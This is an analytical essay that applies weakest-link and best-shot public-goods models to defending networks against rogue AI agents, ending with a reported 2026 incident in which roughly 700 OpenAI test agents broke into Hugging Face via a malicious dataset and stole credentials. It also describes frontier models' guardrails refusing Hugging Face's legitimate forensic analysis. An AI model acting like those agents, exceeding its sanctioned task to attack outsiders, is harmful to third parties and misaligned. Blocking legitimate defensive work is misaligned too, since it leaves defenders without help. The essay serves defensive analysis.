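# Weakest-link and best-shot defence against rogue AI agents

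## Rogue AI agents and three ways that defences combine

Economists use the names weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort for three ways that many people's efforts combine into a shared level of protection. A weakest-link defence is as good as its worst-kept part. A best-shot defence is as good as the single strongest effort, and in a total-effort defence everyone's efforts add up. Economists developed these categories for problems such as sea walls, alliances and counter-terrorism, but they also apply to AI systems that slip out of human control. They bear on whether people are protected from those systems if the most capable AI stays under human direction and stays ahead of them.

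An AI agent is an AI model with tools. It can run commands on a computer, search the web, send messages or spend money, and it carries on from step to step without a person approving each one. A *rogue agent* is an AI agent pursuing aims that neither its developer nor its operator approved. An agent that works against its owner from inside the owner's data centre is rogue, even though it hasn't escaped. If a thief uses an agent to break into a bank, the agent is not rogue, because its operator wanted the break-in. The press uses the term more loosely. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal* (2026) mentions "rogue agents" while discussing why businesses hesitate to trust the agents they deploy.

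A *target* is anything a rogue agent could attack or use, such as a network, a supplier, a computer or a person. The definition includes use because some targets may suffer no damage, such as a rented server that runs a copy of the agent or a person paid to run an errand for it. Finally, the *frontier lead* is the margin by which the strongest AI systems under human direction exceed the rogue agents in ability. Treating it as a single margin is a simplification, because a system could be well ahead at finding software flaws and only slightly ahead at persuading people.

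*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether good AIs can defeat bad ones, and answers that a lot depends on what the rogue AI is up against. A rogue AI facing only humans might bide its time and turn people against each other, or build up technology at a secret base, but it might not get so far against other AIs of similar strength. That seems right but incomplete, because "what it is up against" covers both how strong the best opponent is and whether that opponent's strength helps everybody else.

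The distinction already matters for policy. In August 2026, Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* argued for giving defenders broad access to the best models for finding flaws and reviewing code, with tighter controls on features that allow large attacks, such as unsupervised internet connections. The proposal would have little point if a strong model in one laboratory protected everyone, including those who couldn't use it.

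### One city and its walls

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the Berkeley economist Hal Varian explains the three rules using the example of a walled city. In the first case, one wall protects the city and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts, so it makes no difference who laid which stone. In the second, the wall varies in height and the city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point, so making the other stretches taller doesn't help. In the third, there are several walls and only the highest one matters, so the lower walls add no protection.

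Write $x_i$ for the effort of defender $i$, with $n$ defenders in all, and $F$ for the protection that results. Then:

- total effort: $F = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$
- weakest link: $F = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$
- best shot: $F = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$

Varian writes the formulas for two people, but they extend unchanged to any number. He treats $F$ as raising the probability of success, so a higher wall makes success more likely but does not guarantee it.

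For AI, let part of each $x_i$ be the ability of the AI systems that defender $i$ uses. A frontier lead, meaning the lead of the best human-directed systems over the rogue agents, then appears as a high $x_i$ for whoever runs those systems. How much the lead helps other people depends on which of the three formulas describes the defence. Under the weakest-link formula, the defence is only as strong as the defender with the lowest $x_i$, who may be running old software with no AI help. The lead can therefore be large while the least protected defender is weaker than the rogue agent.

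### Protection as a public good

The three rules come from the economics of public goods. The provider of a public good cannot easily keep other people from benefiting, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1967) begins by calling national defence a classic example. Stopping a rogue agent can have the same two properties. If a security team shuts one down, the owners of every network it would have attacked next benefit, including owners who never heard of the agent and paid nothing towards the search. Other kinds of protection are private. For example, a company that keeps good backups can restore its own files, but those backups do not help other companies.

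People already call AI safety as a whole a global public good. Participants in a dialogue on AI risk in Venice, whose statement appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, held that it must be recognised as one because the risks are global. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) more cautiously asked whether and how the idea helps, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. But even if the label fits, it doesn't specify how contributions combine.

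Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everybody supplied. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned this in a 1983 paper on the voluntary provision of public goods. He called this rule summation (Varian calls it total effort) and introduced the weakest-link and best-shot rules as alternatives.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's best-known example, a low-lying island named Anarchia. The sea may rise, and each islander decides how high a dyke to build on their own stretch of coast. The whole island floods once water comes over the lowest dyke, so everyone has exactly as much protection as that dyke gives. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to one of the diagrams, gives the rule as $X = \min x_i$, where $X$ is the amount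 of the good available to the community and $x_i$ is what individual $i$ contributes. Hirshleifer expected it to hold wherever each person has, in effect, a veto over the total, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. He thought the best-shot rule suits cases with a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community, which anyone's effort has a chance of winning.

Later writers give examples that are easier to picture. A convoy crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) points out that research can be best-shot, when the greatest effort achieves the breakthrough for everyone. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) contrasts asteroid defence with cuts in greenhouse gases. One successful interception of an asteroid protects the whole planet, whereas emissions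 cuts add up across countries, so one country's cuts are not enough if the others go on polluting.

Varian applied the scheme to computer systems. His motivating case was a team of programmers and system administrators whose combined effort determines how reliable and secure a system is. This is much closer to the problem of rogue agents than dykes are, though Varian considers a generic attacker and does not discuss AI. In defence economics, Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's idea to alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons. He found that different rules can have profoundly different implications for policy, which we should also expect for AI.

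### Finding an agent and keeping one out

Suppose a rogue agent is running on rented servers, and security firms, cloud companies and government agencies are all looking for it. If one of them finds it and has it switched off, everyone is protected from it, even if the other searchers were slow or badly equipped. The search is therefore a best-shot defence, at least if finding the agent is enough to remove it.

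Suppose instead that the agent is looking for a way into any network where it can run unobserved. Even if a thousand well-run networks keep it out, it succeeds if it finds one with no guard. This defence is weakest-link. The people, the tools and the frontier lead could be the same in both cases.

*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) describes a close parallel among intelligence agencies. When the CIA and the FBI try to uncover a terrorist plot, only one of them needs to succeed, so their joint effort equals the best single effort. When terrorists attack a country, the same agencies lose if any one attack gets through, so their joint effort equals the weakest single effort. The paper's model also shows why the two rules keep occurring together. It sets a group whose strength is its maximum effort against a group whose strength is its minimum effort, so a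 single success for the first group is enough to defeat the second. By this account, a hidden terrorist network can be defeated by a single failure, because detecting one plot can expose the rest. Whether hidden AI agents are exposed in the same way depends on whether finding one copy leads the searchers to the others.

Brooks raises a serious objection to the island story, which also affects the network example. A worried islander can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbours. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. The worried one has to fortify the equivalent of three sides of the square instead of two, which costs more, but the neighbour's neglect no longer floods them. The two can then have quite different amounts of protection, and the weakest dyke no longer determines how well each is protected. Brooks concludes that the most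 famous example of a weakest-link good is a poor one.

A company can build the equivalent of an inner dyke in its computer network by cutting the connections to a careless supplier, or by limiting what an intruder who came in through the supplier could reach. If the harm in question is damage to that company, its protection may depend mostly on its own effort, and the supplier's poor security is largely the supplier's problem. But if the harm is that a rogue agent gains any computer to run on, the company's inner defences don't help, since the agent can run on the supplier's machines without entering the company's network. Whether the supplier's unguarded network is a weakest link therefore depends on which harm the defence is meant to prevent, and no single rule covers all of cybersecurity.

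Game theorists have a neat way of expressing the difference. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players with limited resources divide them among several contests, and each contest goes to whoever put more into it. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the example of a defender protecting a collection of websites. In the classic game the defender's score is the total value of the contests won:

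$$u = \sum_{c} v_c \cdot \mathbf{1}(x_c \ge y_c)$$

Here $v_c$ is the value of contest $c$, $x_c$ and $y_c$ are what the defender and the attacker put into it, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) gives the weakest-link version, where the defender scores 1 if $x_i \ge y_i$ on every node $i$ of the system, and otherwise scores nothing. A defender who holds 99 of 100 equally valuable websites has 99% of the available value under the classic scoring and zero under the other. (The classic sum runs over targets saved, so it is a different thing from total effort, where the efforts themselves add up behind one wall.)

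A single loss can count as total failure when targets are physically connected. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives computer systems, power grids and oil pipelines as examples, because the failure of one component may disable the whole. It adds that targets with no physical connection can be linked through what people care about, since one spectacular terrorist attack may make a whole counter-terrorism policy look like a failure. For rogue agents, this second kind of link may be the more important one. Hospitals on different continents have almost no physical connection, but if what people fear is a rogue agent gaining a foothold in any hospital, a breach at one counts as a failure of the whole defence.

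A rogue agent also has to search for the unguarded network, whereas rising water reaches every dyke at once and spills over the lowest. The agent may never find that network, or may be detected while searching. But it can choose where to attack and return with a different method. The minimum is therefore a cautious estimate of how well protected people are, and it becomes more accurate the more easily the agent can search.

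### Mixed cases

Pure cases are probably rare. Varian grants that many systems involve a mixture, and Arce and Sandler say the extreme forms are uncommon among the global problems they studied. They prefer "weaker-link" and "better-shot". In a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution has the largest marginal effect, the second smallest has the next largest, and so on. Their examples include protection against computer viruses among networked users, where the most careless user affects everyone's safety the most but the care of the others still counts. In a better-shot good, the order is reversed. They cite the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, where even the second-best effort brought benefits.

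Hirshleifer had a simple formula for the middle ground. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, so that $x_1$ is the smallest and $x_I$ the largest among $I$ people, and give each a weight:

$$X = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_I x_I$$

If every weight is 1, this is the plain sum. If $w_1$ is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that decrease from the first term to the last give the rules in between. Putting all the weight on the last term gives the best-shot rule. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) uses a different formula, $G = (\sum_j \beta_j g_j^{\rho})^{1/\rho}$, where $G$ is the amount of the public good, the $g_j$ are the contributions and the $\beta_j$ are weights. With equal weights of 1, setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the sum. $G$ approaches the smallest contribution as $\rho$ becomes very negative, and the largest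 as $\rho$ becomes very large. The three rules are therefore points on one scale, and a real defence can fall anywhere along it.

Defences can also be mixed in a more ordinary way, with different rules for different parts of the job. Suppose a company wants to keep a rogue agent out. If ten analysts watch the same stream of alerts, it may be enough for one of them to notice the intrusion. If three hundred employees have passwords that open the same system, one careless employee may let the agent in. Every hour that anyone spends replacing old machines reduces the backlog. Better AI could help with all of this work, but even excellent monitoring does not by itself fix a careless employee's weak password.

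None of the economists quoted here was writing about rogue AI agents, so deciding which rule fits an AI defence is a judgement about how that defence works. It has to start from the harm and what would count as stopping it. We can then ask whether the harm would become more likely if the worst defender got worse and nobody else changed. If not, the defence looks best-shot. If so, we can ask whether extra effort by the best defender could make up for the loss. If it fully could, the efforts add up. If nothing the others did would help, the defence is weakest-link.

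## What a stronger leading defender adds under each rule

Suppose a rogue agent is hiding from hunters while it looks for a network to break into. Put everyone's ability on one scale. The agent has ability $a$, both at hiding and at breaking in. The hunters have skills $h_1, \dots, h_m$, and the $n$ targets have protection levels $d_1, \dots, d_n$. The search is a best-shot defence, so the hunters find the agent if

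$$\max(h_1, \dots, h_m) > a.$$

Keeping the agent out is a weakest-link defence, so it gets in somewhere if

$$a > \min(d_1, \dots, d_n).$$

### Relative lead and absolute ability

The hunters succeed when the best hunter's skill, $H$, exceeds the agent's skill, $a$. If the best hunter uses the strongest AI under human direction, $H - a$ is the frontier lead. The outcome of the search depends only on this difference, so it doesn't change if the hunters and the agent improve by the same amount.

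The second condition doesn't contain $H$. It compares the agent's absolute ability with the protection of the worst-guarded target, and making the leading defender ten times stronger changes neither.

For example, let the agent's ability be 3, the best hunter's skill 5 and the lowest protection 4. The hunters find the agent, and it can't break in anywhere. Then AI improves by three points across the board, while the owner of the worst-guarded target changes nothing. The agent is now at 6 and the best hunter at 8. The lead is still 2 and the hunters still find the agent, but 6 is more than 4, so it can now break in. (Whether they find it before it does any damage there depends on speed, which these formulas leave out.)

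We can also work out how large a lead would be enough. Write $L$ for the lead, so that $a = H - L$, and $d_{\min}$ for the lowest protection. The agent stays out only if

$$L \ge H - d_{\min}.$$

In the example, the necessary lead was 1 before the improvement and 4 after it, so a lead that stayed at 2 was more than enough at first and then too small.

Whether a larger lead protects the worst-guarded target also depends on how the lead grows. If the leader improves by five points and the agent stays the same, the lead and the lead that the defence needs both rise by five, so the target is no safer. The target is safer if the lead grows because people keep the agent's ability down, for instance by stopping it from getting stronger models or more computers.

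The leader's strength affects the second condition if the leader owns the weakest target or uses its tools to help whoever does. A lead may also give defenders time to repair a weakness before rogue agents can use it.

Under total effort, any improvement by the leader strengthens the defence in proportion to the leader's share. Suppose many defenders build one wall with a total strength of 100, and the leader supplies 40 of it. If the leader doubles its contribution, the wall's strength rises to 140. That would stop an agent whose ability had grown from 60 to 120, but not one at 150, however far the leader's own systems were ahead of that agent.

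### Odds instead of thresholds

Real defences rarely have such sharp thresholds. A well-guarded network sometimes falls, and a badly guarded one may survive because the agent tried the wrong password. So let target $j$ hold with probability $p_j$, and let hunter $i$ find the agent with probability $q_i$. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of any other, then

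$$P(\text{all targets hold}) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n,$$

$$P(\text{some hunter succeeds}) = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_m).$$

Reliability engineers call the first arrangement a series system and the second a parallel system. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) applies both to components under deliberate attack. There, $p_j$ can be either the chance that a component survives intact or the fraction of its work that it still does, as when a contested road stays open to 65% of its traffic. The first reading fits break-ins better, because an agent that has only partly broken into a component can still run on it.

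With 1,000 targets that each hold with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them hold is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. If 999 of the targets were perfect and the last held with probability 0.5, that chance would be 0.5. If nine hunters each succeed with probability 0.05 and a tenth succeeds with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one of them finds the agent is about 0.69. Raising the best hunter's probability to 0.9 increases that chance to about 0.94.

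These results differ from what a strict minimum or maximum would give. In the first example the minimum is 0.999, much higher than 0.37, because the strict rule ignores how many targets there are. A thousand small risks add up to a large one even when no target is obviously weak. In the hunters' case the maximum is 0.5, and the nine weak hunters together add another 0.19.

Under the products, as under the strict rules, an improvement helps most when it goes to the weakest target or the best hunter. With two targets at 0.5 and 0.9, both hold with probability 0.45. Adding 0.1 to the weaker one raises this to 0.54, while adding 0.1 to the stronger raises it to 0.50. Among the ten hunters, if the improvement of 0.4 that took the best one to 0.9 had gone to a weak one instead, the overall probability of success would have been only about 0.82. In Arce and Sandler's terms, the products are weaker-link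 and better-shot.

The products assume that outcomes are independent, which is a strong assumption. The strict rules describe outcomes that move together. If all 1,000 targets run the same software, so that any attack that beats one beats them all, the chance that they all hold is 0.999, the strict minimum, although in the remaining case the agent gets all 1,000. If the weak hunters catch only agents that the best hunter would have caught anyway, the chance of success falls from 0.69 to 0.5, the strict maximum.

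Hausken's remedy is to merge closely dependent components into larger ones until the results are roughly independent. A hundred clinics that log in through one supplier might then count as one target.

### When the leader's strength helps a little

Between these extremes, extra strength in the leader may help, but not without limit. The formula from Cornes and Hartley covers these cases. If every one of the $n$ strengths gets the weight $1/n$, their formula becomes the generalised mean:

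$$M_\rho = \left(\frac{x_1^{\rho} + x_2^{\rho} + \dots + x_n^{\rho}}{n}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the ordinary average. Setting it to $-1$ gives the harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller numbers. For strengths 2 and 8, the harmonic mean is $2/(1/2 + 1/8) = 3.2$. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which for two strengths is the square root of their product.

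The table starts from strengths of 2 and 8, and then improves either the stronger defender or the weaker one.

| How the strengths combine | 2 and 8 | 2 and 80 | 3 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmonic mean ($\rho = -1$) | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Geometric mean ($\rho \to 0$) | 4 | 12.6 | 4.9 |
| Average ($\rho = 1$) | 5 | 41 | 5.5 |
| Maximum | 8 | 80 | 8 |

Under the harmonic mean, making the stronger defender ten times stronger raises the result only from 3.2 to 3.9. Further improvement can't take the result past $2/(1/2) = 4$, because the stronger defender's term, $1/x$, only shrinks towards zero. Improving the weaker defender from 2 to 3 raises the result more than any improvement in the stronger one could.

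The same thing happens for every negative $\rho$, because $x^\rho$ goes to zero as $x$ grows and the other defenders set a ceiling. The ceiling is lower in larger groups. With 99 other defenders at strength 2, even an infinitely strong leader raises the harmonic mean to only 2.02.

When $\rho$ is zero or positive, strengthening the leader can raise the combined defence without limit, though perhaps very slowly. With 100 defenders combined by the geometric mean, making the leader ten times stronger raises the result by about 2.3%.

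Estimating $\rho$ for an actual defence against rogue agents would be hard, but its sign is easier to judge. We can ask whether protection would rise without limit if the best defender kept improving without limit and everyone else stayed the same. The answer may be yes for a search of public networks, but it is probably no for passwords at thousands of separate companies.

### Routes and layers

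A harm usually takes several steps, and there is often more than one way to bring it about. A *route* is a sequence of steps by which a rogue agent could cause a given harm, and a *layer* is a safeguard on a route, which stops the attempt if it holds. Along one route the agent has to beat every layer, so the route is as strong as its strongest layer. But the agent needs only one route. The strength of the whole system is therefore

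$$S = \min_{\text{routes } r}\ \max_{\text{layers } \ell \text{ on } r} s_\ell,$$

where $s_\ell$ is the strength of layer $\ell$.

Suppose an agent wants to move money out of a company. It could take over an employee's account and face a login check of strength 9 and a spending limit of strength 3. Or it could come in through a supplier's software and face the supplier's code review, of strength 4, and the company's monitoring, of strength 2. The routes are (9, 3) and (4, 2), their strengths are 9 and 4, and the system scores 4. An agent of ability 5 fails at the login check but gets past both safeguards on the supplier route.

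Strengthening the login check from 9 to 90 doesn't change the system's score, because the supplier route is still weaker. Raising either layer on the supplier route to 6 raises the score to 6, and strengthening that route further helps until the score reaches 9, after which the employee route is the weaker one. If somebody then opens a third route with a single layer of strength 1, the score drops to 1.

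The leader's strength counts in full only when its layer lies on every route. If the strongest available AI, with strength 20, checked all outgoing payments, both routes would pass through its layer and the system would score 20. The same AI could add nothing if it were placed at the login check instead.

Unlike the strict version, the odds version gives credit for second-best layers. If a route has three independent layers that each hold with probability 0.9, an attempt gets through with probability 0.001. A thousand such routes all hold with probability 0.37, as in the earlier example. With six layers on each route, that probability rises to 0.999. Similarly, in Hausken's model, the defender does as well as possible when each group has infinitely many parallel components, for any finite number of groups in series. But the probabilities of holding fall sharply if the layers share a flaw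 and fail together.

Paarporn and Marden describe the reverse arrangement, in which the defender needs only one path and the attacker has to block them all. Suppose (9, 3) and (4, 2) are two lines for emergency messages, and each line works only if both of its relay stations do. The weakest-link rule applies within each line, giving strengths of 3 and 2. The best-shot rule applies between the lines, because the defender can use the better one, so the score is 3. Hausken found that, with comparable components, the defender prefers the first arrangement, in which every group has to hold but contains substitutes.

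### An attacker who can stay away

The analysis so far has treated the agent's effort as fixed. An agent that can choose how hard to attack may decide that a target isn't worth the effort, and defenders could then benefit from strength they never have to use.

Varian models one defender and one attacker. The defender puts in effort $x$ at a cost of $c$ per unit and gains $v$ if the system works. The attacker puts in $y$ at a cost of $d$ per unit and gains $w$ if the system fails. The system works with probability $P(x - y)$, which depends only on net effort. The defender chooses $x$ and the attacker chooses $y$ to maximise

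$$vP(x-y) - cx \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\,[1 - P(x-y)] - dy.$$

Each side would stop adding effort when one more unit costs as much as it gains. For the defender that means $P'(x-y) = c/v$, and for the attacker $P'(x-y) = d/w$, where $P'$ is the effect of a little more net effort. Unless the two ratios are equal, both conditions can't hold at once, so one side must end up at a limit. According to Varian, the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If that is the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If it is the attacker, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker makes just enough to keep the defender at that maximum.

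Varian's reasoning has a gap. He assumes that each extra unit of net effort protects less than the one before. That is sensible for the defender, but it implies that each extra unit of attack does more damage than the one before, so the attacker does best by either doing nothing or going all out. The moderate effort in Varian's second case satisfies the attacker's equation, but it is the attacker's worst choice. In the first case, the attacker gives up only if an all-out attack would leave it worse off than not attacking.

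For example, let $P = 1 - e^{-(x-y)}$ while $x$ is at least $y$, let effort cost both sides 1 per unit, and let success be worth 10 to the defender and 5 to the attacker. The defender has the lower ratio of cost to value and chooses $x \approx 2.3$, so the system works with probability 0.9 if nobody attacks. An attacker who does nothing still expects $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ from chance failures. An attacker who also puts in 2.3 cancels the defence completely and nets 2.7. Attacking is therefore worthwhile, but the defender would then want to put in more, which would make the attacker want to stop, so their efforts never settle. An attacker does better by staying away only if it can't put in more than about 1.25 units of effort. Deterrence in this model therefore depends on the agent's absolute capacity as well as on the comparison of costs.

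In a related model, one side can still give up. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, study contests whose outcome depends on the difference between efforts and on chance. At most one contestant makes any effort when chance has a medium or large role, while some contestants vary their effort at random when its role is small.

A frontier lead can naturally be read as better AI lowering the leader's cost $c$. That may persuade an agent to leave the leader's network alone. But the agent makes the same comparison for every other target, and it will find some with old software and a high cost of defence. Hausken describes this as a substitution effect, which benefits the attacker in a series system because success against any one component is enough. Deterring attacks on the leader may then only move them elsewhere.

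### Holding every front

Other economists have included the choice among targets in their models. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected net gain is zero even if it has an advantage at each one. The defender also sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

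*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* models a contest between a defender and an attacker over $n$ targets. The defender holds a target with probability $x_D/(x_D + x_A)$, where $x_D$ and $x_A$ are the two sides' efforts there. Success is worth $v_D$ to the defender and $v_A$ to the attacker. In equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its own plan, the result depends on whether $v_D$ is at least $(n-1)v_A$.

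If it is, both sides put effort into every target, and the defender outspends the attacker in the ratio $v_D/v_A$. All the targets then hold with probability

$$\left(\frac{v_D}{v_D + v_A}\right)^n.$$

When there are four targets and the defender values success five times as much as the attacker does, each target holds with probability 5/6, and all four hold with probability 0.48.

If $v_D$ is smaller than $(n-1)v_A$, the defender gives up everywhere with probability $1 - v_D/((n-1)v_A)$. With 1,000 targets and success worth a hundred times as much to the defender as to the attacker, the defender gives up about 90% of the time. The rest of the time it outspends the attacker by 999 to 1 at every target, so each target holds with probability 0.999 and all of them hold with probability 0.37. Overall, the defence succeeds about 4% of the time.

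Paarporn and Marden give a similar result for a contest in which the larger effort at a target always wins. The defender has a budget $X$ and the attacker a budget $Y$, and each has to keep to its budget only on average. The defender holds all $n$ targets with probability

$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{X}{2nY} & \text{if } X < nY \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{nY}{2X} & \text{if } X \ge nY. \end{cases}$$

The number of targets, $n$, only multiplies the attacker's budget, $Y$, so the defender has the same chance of success as it would protecting one target against an attacker with $n$ times the budget. A defender with ten times the attacker's budget succeeds with probability 0.95 when there is one target, 0.5 when there are ten, and 0.005 when there are a thousand. To reach 0.95 with a thousand targets, it would need 10,000 times the attacker's budget. In equilibrium, the defender draws an amount at random and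 spends that amount on every target, while the attacker spends everything on one target chosen at random.

These models have one defender, who can move effort to wherever it is needed, so the leader's strength still counts, though only after division by $n$. In practice, the networks that a rogue agent might attack belong to thousands of owners, and the leader can't simply move its security staff or AI systems into them. Where it can't, the defence is weaker than in these models, because the weakest target gets none of the leader's extra strength.

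Hausken's results are more encouraging for a defender with a large lead. He sets the chance of holding a component at $t^m/(t^m + T^m)$, where $t$ is the defender's effort, $T$ is the attacker's, and $m$ measures how decisively the larger effort wins. Even in a series system, a sufficiently disadvantaged attacker gains nothing if $m$ is high enough. Suppose the defender puts in twice the attacker's effort at each of 1,000 targets. With $m = 1$, each target holds with probability 2/3, and the chance that they all hold is practically zero. With $m = 10$ that chance is about 0.38, and with $m = 20$ it is about 0.999. A modest advantage can therefore protect a very large number of targets, provided the defender has it at every target and chance has little effect on the result.

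Drawing on Hirshleifer, Hausken cautions that this formula suits an even battlefield with full information. Where there are places to hide and information is poor, a formula based on the difference between efforts may be better. Under that formula, even an undefended component has some chance of surviving. A hunt for rogue agents looks more like the second case.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, come closest to the picture of routes and layers. Their defender must hold every one of several networks, and some of those networks hold as long as any one of their targets does. If we read each such network as a route and each of its targets as a layer, the defender's exposure is

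$$E = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{n_r},$$

where $n_r$ is the number of layers on route $r$. A route with a single layer adds 1 to the exposure, and a route with four layers adds a quarter. What matters is then $\alpha = v_D/(v_A E)$. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the attacker stays away with probability $1 - 1/\alpha$. If it is below 1, the defender leaves everything unguarded with probability $1 - \alpha$.

Suppose there are ten routes with one layer each, and success is worth eight times as much to the defender as to the attacker. Exposure is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, so the defender gives up a fifth of the time. A second layer on every route halves the exposure and raises $\alpha$ to 1.6. The defender now always puts up a defence, and the attacker stays away 37.5% of the time. If only the leader adds layers to its route, exposure can't fall below 9 however many it adds, and $\alpha$ stays under 0.89.

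In every equilibrium of this model, the defender guards at most one layer on each route, chosen at random. The attacker doesn't know which one, so it has to spend effort on all of them. Guarding at random works only if the defender can conceal or quickly change what it is guarding, as with random monitoring, because an agent that could scout the route first would spend no effort on the unguarded layers.

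The attacker strikes at most one route. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, a newer paper on attacks of several types, derives an upper limit on the defender's chances by considering an attacker who uses the same tactic and puts all its effort into one randomly selected type.

*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* reports an experiment on how attackers behave, in which 96 Purdue University students spread tokens over four targets as attackers or defenders. When the side with more tokens on a target always won it, attackers went for at most one target in 89% of rounds with a low prize and 81% with a high one, much as the theory predicts. Under the lottery rule, the theory predicts an attack on all four targets, but attackers did that in only 24% of low-prize rounds and 32% of high-prize rounds. They attacked at most one target more than half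 the time.

The students may have concentrated on one target because one success was enough to win, even though this seems to have lowered their earnings. Excluding the most extreme overspending, students under the lottery rule with a low prize earned an average of 3.83 tokens when they attacked one target and 6.66 when they attacked all four. An AI agent that can run many copies of itself may find it easier to attack every target at once, so defenders shouldn't assume they will face only one attack at a time.

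## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents: Hugging Face and other exposed targets

Over six days in July 2026, roughly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which drew on a review by the independent evaluator METR. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to download. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were rogue because nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack or knew about it.

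Some experts dislike that word. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes the computing professor Vishal Misra, who said the agents did what their training had taught them and blamed lax security around the test. Misra has a point about the agents' final goal, since they were trying to do well on a hacking test that OpenAI had set them. But OpenAI hadn't approved breaking into another company to do well on it, and Hugging Face's security staff faced the same intruders whatever word is used.

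### What the agents reached

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents entered through the system that processes user-uploaded datasets. A malicious dataset made one of the processing machines run their code. They collected credentials (the keys that programs use to log in to each other) and moved into several internal groups of computers over a weekend.

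The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for Hugging Face's services. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, datasets or apps, and it verified that its published software was clean. It was still checking whether they had reached any customer or partner data.

The reliability of a finding of "no evidence" depends on the records behind it. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which a forum user quotes at length (skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). The timeline covers about 17,600 actions the company recovered, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The agents were inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days. The software developer Simon Willison notes that they had administrator control of several groups of computers in under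 13 hours (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a pattern across several warnings. Its monitoring system uses language models to pick out real warnings from the daily security alerts. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

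The defenders can't be credited with stopping all the agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of them stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over the complete log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Speed matters because a company that doesn't know which keys an intruder holds must either replace all its keys or leave some stolen ones working.

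### Models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with frontier models through their developers' commercial services, but the safety guardrails blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the guardrails couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face's disclosure mentions using it only for the analysis afterwards.

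Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the agents had better models. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which OpenAI later identified in a technical report as the main driver. OpenAI had made these models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure what they could do, while the models that refused to help Hugging Face had their guardrails in place.

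We can add this to the earlier formulas. Let $s_k$ be the strength of model $k$, and let $A_i$ be the set of models that defender $i$ can actually use for a task. The best AI available to that defender is then

$$b_i = \max_{k \in A_i} s_k,$$

which may be well below $H$, the strength of the best defender anywhere. For Hugging Face's log analysis, $b_i$ was the strength of GLM-5.2. Better models existed, but they contributed nothing to this part of its defence.

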